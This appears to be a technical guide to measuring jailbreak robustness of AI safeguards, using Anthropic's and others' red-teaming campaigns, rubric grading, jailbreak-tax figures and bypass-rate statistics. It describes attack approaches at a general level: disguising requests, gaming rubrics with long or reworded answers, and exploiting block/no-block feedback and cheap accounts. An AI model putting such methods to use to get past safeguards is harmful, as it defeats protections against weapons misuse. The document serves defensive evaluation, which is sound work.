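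Published jailbreaks can enter the training data more gradually. Anthropic's synthetic examples include text in the style of known jailbreaks, so each round of retraining can make a test based on those jailbreaks easier without making the detector better at stopping new ones. If stored attacks succeed less often over time while human attackers keep finding weaknesses as quickly as before, that is a warning sign. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming as well.

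## Running a human red-teaming campaign

Unlike stored attacks, human testers can adapt to the safeguard they face. To measure how well the safeguard resists them, a developer chooses harmful questions, pays testers to get the model to answer them, and grades the answers. Anthropic has published results from six such campaigns, and each campaign's rules affect what its results mean.

### Questions, testers and access

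Sharma and colleagues chose ten CBRN questions for the campaign against Anthropic's prototype, all worded to reveal nothing dangerous. Later campaigns used eight. A campaign needs several questions because testers are looking for a universal jailbreak. With only one question, a tester could succeed with a jailbreak that works only on that subject.

The choice of questions can greatly change the result. In the prototype campaign, more than 30 of the 85 valid reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. If all ten questions had been like the easiest, the same safeguard would have looked much weaker. Sharma and colleagues advise choosing questions that a malicious person would really need answered.

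Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to report security faults). About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus scored most of the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

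The testers used the guarded model through Anthropic's API, and the researchers told them how the safeguard was built. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered this access before the system's release so that the company could fix faults. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a continuing programme that covers released systems and tests whether the company's monitoring detects the vulnerabilities.

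Testers submitted the model's answers with message IDs, so Anthropic could look up the original exchange and confirm that it matched the submission. For most of the prototype campaign, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

A developer also has to check which part of the system failed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic disclosed the fault and did not count the report against the classifiers. That is reasonable for measuring the classifiers alone, but a real attacker would have received the same text.

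### Grading answers against a rubric

HackerOne's staff used Claude to grade each answer against a rubric, a checklist of points that a full answer should contain. To write the rubric, the researchers collected five answers to the target question from a model without refusal training. A language model listed the main points of each answer, then combined the lists and kept the points that appeared in most of them.

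The unguarded answers also set the pass mark. If they cover $\bar{s}$ points of the rubric on average, then

$$\text{pass mark} = \left\lceil \frac{\bar{s}}{2} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A typical unguarded answer covers about two-thirds of the rubric, so the pass mark is usually well below half of the points available.

Suppose the question is how to mend a punctured bicycle tyre and the rubric has ten points. Five unguarded answers cover 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 of them, an average of 7. Half of that is 3.5, so an answer needs at least 4 points to pass.

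| Rubric point | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Take off the wheel | Yes | No |
| Lever the tyre off the rim | Yes | No |
| Find the hole in the inner tube | No | No |
| Remove the thorn or glass | No | No |
| Roughen the rubber around the hole | No | Yes |
| Spread the glue and let it dry | No | Yes |
| Press on the patch | No | Yes |
| Refit the tube without pinching it | No | No |
| Refit the wheel | Yes | No |
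| Pump to the marked pressure | Yes | No |
| Total | 4 (pass) | 3 (fail) |

Answer A passes even though it never mentions a hole or a patch and could have come from a general guide to changing tyres. Answer B explains the repair itself but fails because the rubric gives every point the same weight.

Testers took advantage of this in the prototype campaign. In the most successful reports, some testers reworded the question until it was nearly harmless and collected general science that overlapped with the rubric. Others asked for very long answers, which were likely to cover more of the rubric's points. Sharma and colleagues read many of the high-scoring answers and judged them less useful than answers from an unguarded model. The scores therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help the testers obtained, although this judgement comes from the safeguard's developer.

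When an answer is disguised, a language model first turns it back into plain English, with instructions not to add or correct anything. Correcting a mistake would give the attack credit for information that the user never received.

The standard for "success" also varies between tests. In the automated test where 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded, the pass mark was a quarter of the unguarded score, with a minimum of two points. For the puncture question, the pass mark would be two points instead of four, but a second language model also had to classify the answer as addressing the question.

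The standard also rises with the ability of the model that writes the unguarded answers. An answer with half the detail of a strong model's could be more dangerous than a weak model's full answer, so two universal jailbreaks that pass the same test on different models may give an attacker very different amounts of help.

### Why an answer that gets through may still be poor

Disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this loss with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them plainly. Under two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%.

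Each question in this test has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Under the first attack, Claude scored only slightly higher. An attacker could get a long, confident-sounding answer past the classifiers, but much of it could be wrong, and a novice might not find out until the instructions failed.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives this loss its name and defines it as the share of the model's original usefulness that disappears:

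$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{u_{\text{plain}} - u_{\text{jailbroken}}}{u_{\text{plain}}}$$

Here $u$ is usefulness, such as accuracy on a test. The jailbroken figure includes only cases where the jailbreak worked, so refusals do not count as wrong answers. For the Opus 4 results, the formula gives losses of about 56% and 34%.

Rubric grading catches part of this loss, because a garbled answer covers fewer points. But it can miss a single wrong detail that would ruin the result, since the grader mainly checks whether the expected points are present. The unguarded answers used to write the rubric can also contain errors.

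Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn against relying on the loss of model ability for protection. The two attacks differed so much that attackers can probably find others that damage the model's abilities less.

Later evidence supports the warning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology-related questions. The jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. The strongest attack against Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

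Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that needed reasoning than on tasks that needed recall. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the set that depended least on reasoning. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%. A jailbreak might therefore reduce performance more on a long project than on a single question.

These figures come only from Claude models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues reported the best result from ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, so an attacker who tried only one would usually lose more. They advise developers not to assume a meaningful loss when arguing that a model is safe. A developer who wants to count the loss as protection needs to measure it for the model, attack and task in question.

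### The prototype campaign and the public challenge

The prototype campaign lasted two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of the 113 reports they received answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The best report answered five questions matching that model's full detail, and the best tester answered six across several reports.

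At half the detail, however, nine reports answered at least seven of the ten questions. In its later campaigns, Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions (62.5%) at this level of detail. All nine reports would have met an equivalent standard, since they answered at least 70%. The prototype had serious weaknesses, even though its refusal rate was very high and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

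In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer them one at a time, and an automated grader told them whether each answer passed. Anthropic says 13,960 people tried it. The often-quoted figure of 339 participants counts only those who passed at least one question, and they sent more than 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours.

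Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against its first classifiers. Anthropic probably meant the public challenge, since the prototype campaign found none.

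The challenge gave attackers two advantages they would not normally have. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

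The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on one question. Anthropic estimates that correcting these mistakes would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the answers of the two people who had stopped one question short of the end.

### Four later campaigns

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then ran campaigns against the four systems whose costs and refusal rates appear earlier.

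| System | Guarded model | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found under the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe followed by the ensemble | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

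A jailbreak counts as universal here if it drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The single vulnerability found in the newest system therefore drew such answers to six or seven. One vulnerability is very little data for estimating a bypass rate.

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, and the person who found its vulnerability reported taking 30 hours. The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each, and the one against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours each.

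Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that the quickest find took 30 hours in one campaign, longer than in any of the other three. The oldest system had 13 finds, so its quickest was likely to be fast, whereas the newest had only one, which was necessarily its quickest. Thirty hours is also slightly less than the average for the cascade.

The zeros in the table apply only to the bounty testers. A footnote to the same paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty testers had sent 569,000 queries to the same system without finding one, so a large number of queries is evidently a poor substitute for skilled attackers with good tools.

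The newest system's result of zero could likewise reflect either a stronger safeguard or weaker attackers, because the paper gives no result from outside experts for that system. Government testers have had yet another form of access, which matters when a developer decides what kind of attacker a test represents.

### How the rules of a campaign bias its result

The prototype campaign offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each estimated hour of testing. That is little for skilled security work, especially since most testers will earn much less than the winners. The later campaigns raised the maximum to between $25,000 and $35,000. Higher payments should attract better testers, but someone who found a reliable jailbreak might still keep it or sell it elsewhere, so a campaign can miss attacks that people already know.

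Payment rules also affect when testers stop. In the prototype campaign, testers earned the reward for an answer once it had half the detail of an answer from an unguarded model, so they had little reason to improve it further. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer that reached three-quarters of the unguarded answer's detail. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks than for attacks that got fewer questions answered.

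This rule directs effort towards the attacks that worry Anthropic most, but it may reduce the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers report. A tester whose attack gets answers to six questions might hold it back while trying for eight, and never submit it. Because the rule applied only to the last two systems, it could make them look safer than the earlier ones by this measure.

Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions for these two campaigns and gave testers the previous questions with their rubrics. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that examples improved the submissions and made reports easier to grade. Practice with a rubric can make the safeguard look weaker, because testers learn what a passing answer must contain, while a novice attacker would have no such guide. It can also hide weaknesses if testers focus on requests like the examples and never try subjects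 that the classifiers cover less well.

Testers reported how long each successful attack took to develop, while the researchers estimated the 1,736-hour total from API logs. They divided the logs into five-minute periods and counted each one in which a tester sent a query. A tester who sent queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:22 would be credited with ten minutes, even if they had worked on the attack the whole time.

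The log method misses planning away from the keyboard and can count an automated script as human effort. The 198,000 queries average about 114 per estimated hour, which suggests that at least some testers used scripts. In the prototype campaign, Sharma and colleagues chose the length of the period so that the totals matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. They warn that people may overstate their hours. If so, the estimate would overstate how much work the safeguard withstood.

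Even if a reported time of 30 hours is accurate, an attacker should not expect to succeed that quickly. The figure excludes everyone who tried and failed, and it may also exclude months of practice on earlier systems that a beginner would need first.

The last choice is whose queries to count. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, because some people might have joined to use Claude for other purposes. Without this rule, someone who sent 10,000 ordinary coding questions would add 10,000 failed attacks to the total and make the safeguard look stronger. But the rule can also exclude a careful attacker who tests ideas on harmless questions and rarely triggers the classifiers.

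The 5% rule can also make a stricter safeguard look better than it is. Suppose two groups of testers send 100,000 queries each, and the safeguard refuses 8% of the first group's queries and 4% of the second's. Only the first group's queries count. If a stricter safeguard refused 6% of the second group's queries, all 200,000 would count. If the testers found two vulnerabilities with each safeguard, the number found per query would be half as high for the stricter one, even though it had stopped neither attack.

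## Calculating a bypass rate and its uncertainty

People use "bypass rate" for at least four different measures:

- Attack success per attempt is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer.
- Success per question is the share of target questions that attackers get answered at least once after many attempts.
- The discovery rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers find per thousand queries.
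- Time to the first universal jailbreak is how long someone works before finding one.

A safeguard can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### How the measures can disagree

Suppose testers attack two systems, A and B, with the same eight questions. They spend 100 hours and 10,000 queries on each. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
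| Queries that obtained a harmful answer | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) | A |
| Questions answered at least once | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | B |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.1 (1 found) | 0.4 (4 found) | A |
| Hours to the first universal jailbreak | 12 | None found in 100 | B |

System A has one vulnerability, which lets an attacker get answers to all eight questions. System B has four, each of which lets an attacker get answers to six or seven, and nobody gets an answer to the last question. By counting vulnerabilities, a developer could truthfully call A four times as robust as B, but an attacker who needs all eight answers would do better to attack A.

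The success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of how many questions an attacker can eventually get answered. If each attempt at any of ten questions has an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts per question will get about nine of them answered. If attempts succeed half the time on one question and never on the other nine, the average is still 5%, but the attacker can get only one question answered.

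Counting an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even against a perfect safeguard. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports worst-case results for different attacker budgets in one test and average success per attempt in another. It expects the worst-case results to vary more at high budgets, partly because the grader then has to be right in every scenario.

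A discovery rate of 0.005 per thousand queries means that testers sent about 200,000 queries for each serious weakness they found. This rate is the easiest of the four to misread, because it can be mistaken for a one in 200,000 chance that an attack will work. Once someone has found a weakness, attacks that use it may succeed nearly every time.

### Intervals for Anthropic's discovery rates

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use the discovery rate as their main measure of robustness because their four red-teaming campaigns differed greatly in size. They expect the number of vulnerabilities and the time to the first one to depend much more on how many queries testers send than the rate does. But dividing by the number of queries doesn't remove the uncertainty from finding very few vulnerabilities.

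The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of rare events. If a campaign would produce $\lambda$ finds on average, the chance of exactly $k$ finds is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

An exact 95% interval contains the values of $\lambda$ that fit the observed count reasonably well. If $\lambda$ equaled the lower limit, the testers would have a 2.5% chance of getting at least as many finds as they did. If it equaled the upper limit, they would have a 2.5% chance of getting that many or fewer.

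The newest system had one find in 198,000 queries. The upper limit is the value of $\lambda$ that makes the chance of zero or one find equal to 2.5%:

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.025$$

This gives $\lambda$ = 5.57. For the lower limit, the chance of at least one find must be 2.5%, so $1 - e^{-\lambda} = 0.025$ and $\lambda$ = 0.025. Dividing both limits by 198 gives an interval of 0.0001 to 0.028 finds per thousand queries.

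Anthropic published the counts and rates without intervals. The intervals below are independent calculations from its counts and do not come from its paper.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
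| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe followed by the ensemble | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The newest system has the lowest rate, but the upper end of its interval is more than 200 times the lower end. A second find would have doubled its rate to 0.0101 and moved it from lowest to third lowest.

### Testing whether the newest system is better

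All four intervals overlap, but two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A conditional binomial test compares two systems directly. It takes the total number of finds as given and calculates how they would be expected to divide if both systems had the same true rate.

The oldest and newest systems had 14 finds between them. The newest received 198,000 of their combined 893,000 queries, or 22.2%. If the rates were equal, each find would have had a 22.2% chance of being in the newest system, which would have had about three of the 14 on average. The chance of it having one or none is

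$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

So even if the new design were no better than the old one, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. This is a one-sided test, which only considers results that favour the new design. A two-sided test, which considers differences in either direction, gives about 33%.

The newest system's bypass rate is 3.7 times lower than the oldest's. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the newest system's rate to the oldest's runs from less than 0.01 to 1.8. The newest system is probably better, but the counts alone do not establish that.

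The same method, applied to the other pairs, shows which design changes have the most support.

| Newer design | Compared with | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | Separate classifiers | 0.25 |
| Cascade of external classifiers | Separate classifiers | 0.11 |
| Probe followed by the ensemble | Separate classifiers | 0.15 |
| All three newer designs combined | Separate classifiers | 0.045 |
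| Probe followed by the ensemble | Cascade of external classifiers | 0.51 |

The evidence is strongest for the change from separate classifiers to an exchange classifier, which all three newer designs include. That evidence is still modest, because the three designs were combined only after the results were known, and one of five comparisons can easily have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

The last row is the closest test of what the probe added, but it is almost uninformative, because a result this good or better would have occurred about half the time even if the probe had made no difference. The evidence that the probe improves robustness comes from the stored attacks. The human campaigns mainly show that using much less compute did not obviously weaken the system.

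A longer campaign against the newest system would have given stronger evidence of a difference. If testers had sent it 695,000 queries, as many as the oldest system received, and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four, compared with 13 in the oldest system. The one-sided p-value would then have been about 0.01 or 0.02.

Developers already run similar tests on other safety metrics. OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which is closely related to the conditional binomial test, to compare how often GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor would produce various kinds of disallowed content. It treated p-values below 0.1 as significant and did not correct for testing several categories. At that threshold, testing ten independent categories with no real differences would produce about one significant result on average.

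### Other differences between the campaigns

These calculations account only for chance, but the oldest and newest systems also guarded different models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary of two years of government testing, found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that the guarded model matters little. However, the institute notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that its weaker monitor can't.

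The revised questions and reward rules in the last two campaigns may also have lowered the discovery rate, even if the safeguard had not improved. Repeat participation could have raised the rate, because anyone who took part in several campaigns would have had more practice by the last one.

Anthropic also made queries free for testers in the last two campaigns. Testers had API credits to spend in the earlier campaigns, but in these two they used a version of the model that consumed none. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made the change to reduce friction and prevent misuse of the platform, but it may also have encouraged testers to send more queries for each idea. If a script sends every prompt ten times instead of once and finds the same vulnerabilities, the discovery rate per query falls to a tenth.

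Comparing the cascade with the newest system avoids several of these problems, because both had the same revised questions and reward rules. Unfortunately, that comparison has a p-value of 0.51.

The Poisson model also assumes that queries are independent, and these were not. A tester may spend hundreds of queries refining one idea and then turn it into several successful attacks. Suppose the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system came from only four tricks. Treating the tricks as the independent events would widen that system's interval from 0.010–0.032 to about 0.005–0.048. The p-value comparing the oldest and newest systems would rise from 0.15 to about 0.7.

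A developer with the full logs can account for differences between testers by resampling testers instead of queries. Each resample draws testers at random, with replacement, and keeps all of each person's queries and finds together. The spread of the resulting rates then reflects how much the bypass rate depends on a few people. A hierarchical model can also account for these differences, by estimating variation between testers and between questions separately. The UK AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a hierarchical modelling framework for AI evaluations. Both methods need the number of queries and finds for each tester, which Anthropic's paper does not give.

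A larger sample does not correct for an unrepresentative set of attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If there were 200 independent requests, the 95% interval for Astra would be about 87% to 95%, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the improvement. But the interval would still apply only to attacks like those OpenAI tested.

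### What zero finds can rule out

When testers find nothing, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If they make $n$ independent attempts with no success, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

This works because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. If the true rate were high enough to produce an average of three finds in a campaign of that size, testers would have a 5% chance of finding none. The limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the top of a two-sided interval.

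Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in either of Anthropic's last two systems. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal), a secondary account on a developers' site, reports the same result for more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5.

| System | Effort without a universal jailbreak | Highest rate consistent with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 569,000 queries | One per 190,000 queries |
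| Probe followed by the ensemble | 198,000 queries | One per 66,000 queries |
| Probe followed by the ensemble | 1,736 hours | One per 580 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,000 hours | One per 330 hours |

Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the oldest system, or one per 174,000 queries. Finding none in the newest system is therefore consistent with a rate more than twice as high. If the newest system had the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of finding none.

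The zero count for the cascade gives a tighter upper limit on the rate than the one for the newest system, because testers sent the cascade nearly three times as many queries. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade. That is consistent with the rule of three, which limits the rate only for people like the bounty testers.

Suppose a campaign has 100 testers who send 2,000 queries each. Ninety-nine of them could never break the system, and the other finds one vulnerability per 2,000 queries. On average, the testers find one vulnerability per 200,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand, which is about the same rate as for Anthropic's newest system. An attacker as skilled as the successful tester would find vulnerabilities at 100 times the average rate.

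A campaign can also miss people with the skill to break a system. If one person in 200 had that skill and a developer recruited 50 testers at random, there would be a 78% chance that none of them had it. More queries from the same 50 people would lower the measured rate without making the system any safer against someone with that skill.

For this reason, it makes sense to apply the rule of three to testers as well as queries. None of the 183 active testers in the campaign against Anthropic's 2025 prototype found a universal jailbreak, so up to about 1.6% of similar people, or 160 in 10,000, might have been able to find one with similar effort.

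A bypass rate of zero can also refer to a single known attack. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from an automated search against GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks before OpenAI added further protections and on none afterwards. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this attack, but very weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a new one.

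### How long experts take

Measuring how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak avoids averaging over weak testers. The best public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, which works with developers to test their safeguards. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Bypassing the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. It also warns that the model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate the real risk, because the test did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice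 could use them.

Each time comes from one test, so luck could matter a lot. If an expert's chance of success were the same in every minute of work, the 95% interval for the average time would be about three minutes to six and a half hours for the first model, and about two hours to 11 days for the second. If both models were also equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, though 2% is a little too low because the institute chose this pair to illustrate progress.

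Other comparisons show much less progress. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, says that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Times also varied among the latest models from different companies, with some taking around 30 minutes and others around five hours, according to Davies. A single time for "frontier models" would hide these differences between types of misuse and between companies' models.

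In May 2026, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express reported that the institute's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. This is close to the seven hours for biological misuse, but the two attacks targeted different kinds of misuse, and the article does not say whether the attack on ChatGPT was universal.

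OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to then, often within hours. Some of these worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

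The testers had more information than ordinary attackers, including live feedback from the classifiers. Anthropic says that direct access to classifier scores helped government testers find vulnerabilities faster. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably be slower than "within hours" suggests.

There is no clear later figure. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this claim cannot be converted into expert hours. The titles of the UK AI Security Institute's posts up to 26 October 2026 do not refer to a newer time either.

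In Anthropic's bounty programme, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system. The 30 hours reported for finding it include only the successful tester's work. Counting all testing gives 1,736 hours per vulnerability, with a 95% interval of about 310 to 69,000 hours. A developer should publish both figures and state which hours each includes.

### What a published bypass rate should state

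At a minimum, a developer should give the following information with the rate:

- which of the four measures it is, and what counts as a success, including how many questions the attack must get answered and in how much detail
- the number of successes and the number of attempts, questions, queries or hours behind the rate
- how many separate attacks and testers produced those successes
- a 95% interval, including when the number of successes is zero, and what the calculation treats as independent
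- the refusal rate on ordinary traffic at the tested threshold
- who the attackers were, how much time and money they had, and what they could see
- the exact model and safeguard tested, the dates, and any changes made during the test
- any successful attacks found outside the test

A short report for Anthropic's newest system could read: "Bounty testers with API access found one attack that got the model to answer six or seven of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They sent 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours, so they found 0.005 such attacks per thousand queries (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.028, treating queries as independent). The system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic."

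## Checking what the test assumed about the attacker

A bypass rate applies only to attackers with access similar to the testers'. One tester found a weakness in Anthropic's newest system after 30 hours. That tester might have found it much faster if they had been able to see the classifier's scores, and might never have found it if Anthropic had closed their account on the first day.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers state which attackers their safeguards should stop and what they assume about those attackers. It also separates safeguards that stop users from getting harmful answers, such as probes and classifiers, from those that keep attackers off the service, so a test of the probe and classifier covers only part of the protection.

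A tester should write down seven assumptions about the attacker: how much skill and time they have, what they know about the safeguard, how many attempts they can make, what feedback they get from each attempt, whether they can test the safeguard's layers separately, whether they can get the model's weights or fine-tune it, and whether the developer closes suspicious accounts.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that testers should have at least as much access, information and money as the attackers they represent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The hypothetical developer in their example wants an upper limit on the risk, so it is safer to give testers too much access than too little.

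### What each attempt tells the attacker

Keeping classifier scores private is a weaker barrier to attackers than it looks. Users of a hosted model can't see whether one wording came closer to the threshold than another, but they still learn whether the system blocked each request. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that used only this information to get past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack used accounts exempt from closure. UK AISI doesn't say which version of Anthropic's classifiers it tested, so the result is not evidence that anyone has defeated the probe-based system.

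Hiding scores is still worthwhile, because government testers worked faster when they could see them. But attackers can also learn from repeated yes-or-no feedback, so the developer has to limit how much of it each attacker can collect. Limiting attempts, closing accounts and monitoring across accounts all help.

Attackers also need to know whether an answer is correct, and a novice may discover that it is wrong only when an experiment fails. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle this in a test. The most realistic is to withhold the correct answers from testers and penalise every wrong submission, since a failed experiment would use up a real attacker's time. This works only if the testers don't already know the answers, and people who take part repeatedly will learn them.

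In a more cautious test, testers learn how well each submission scored and can resubmit every five minutes without a penalty. In the most cautious test, they receive the correct answer in advance and must get the model to produce it without pasting it into the prompt. Clymer and colleagues use the five-minute version in their main example. That version, like the grader in Anthropic's public challenge, gives testers feedback that novices would not have.

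### How many attempts, and from how many accounts

If testers find nothing in 198,000 queries, an attacker who can send two million might still find something. It is realistic to assume a limit on attempts when prices and rate limits make that many queries impractical. It is less realistic when queries are cheap and can be scripted, or when one attacker can use many accounts. Anthropic's testers paid nothing for queries in the last two campaigns, an advantage over ordinary customers.

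Closing accounts can limit attempts much more tightly, because most failed attacks leave a record. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted 198,000 queries, all from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so at least 9,900 were refused. If Anthropic had closed an account after every 20 refusals, the testers would have lost nearly 500 accounts.

Closing testers' accounts during a test would waste their time and make the results more erratic. Clymer and colleagues instead leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have lost one, and add the time needed to replace it. A separate team measures how long that takes. The total time is

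$$T = h + kc$$

where $h$ is the hours spent on the attack, $k$ is the number of accounts the attacker would have lost, and $c$ is the hours needed to replace each one.

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in 30 hours and would have lost nine accounts. If a new account takes one hour to open, the total is 39 hours. If identity checks raise the time per account to 40 hours, the total is 390 hours. The same jailbreak then takes ten times as long to find, even though the probe and classifier haven't changed.

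Identity checks support the assumption that the developer can shut an attacker out, but stolen or borrowed identities weaken it. Testers can't legally try everything a criminal would, so Clymer and colleagues suggest using expert judgement to adjust the estimate of how long an attacker takes to replace a closed account. Without that adjustment, the test could make closing accounts look more effective than it is.

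Strict closure rules also affect innocent users. In the earlier invented example, the system wrongly blocks 4.8% of biology exchanges, so a biologist who asks 20 questions a day would reach 20 blocks in about three weeks and lose the account. The hypothetical developer in the safety case suspends an account first, then warns the user, and closes it only if the suspicious requests continue. A fair closure rule will therefore give attackers more attempts than the strict rule in the calculation above.

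### Skill, time and shared jailbreaks

UK AISI says in a note to its post on the automated attack that the method took months of research and development. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who would spend less time, send fewer queries and struggle to carry out the method. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. UK AISI also says that repeated flags on OpenAI's system would probably get an ordinary account banned.

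The point about skill is a good answer to the claim that any novice could have done the same in February. It also fits the safety case's definition of a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

However, a novice could have afforded to run the finished method. UK AISI estimates that the attack cost about $330 to run against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's. The attack on Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as bounty testers sent to the probe-based system. The barriers for novices are therefore the difficulty of sending that many queries without losing access and, unless someone shares a working tool, the expertise needed to build the method.

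Sharing a finished jailbreak could remove both the need for skill and the risk of exposure. Clymer and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if a program can apply it automatically or a person can apply it with trivial effort, so using one takes almost no skill, even if finding it took a lot. Recipients also don't have to send the failed queries that might have exposed its developer. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier ten-minute bypass shows how quickly an attack can succeed when the weakness is already public.

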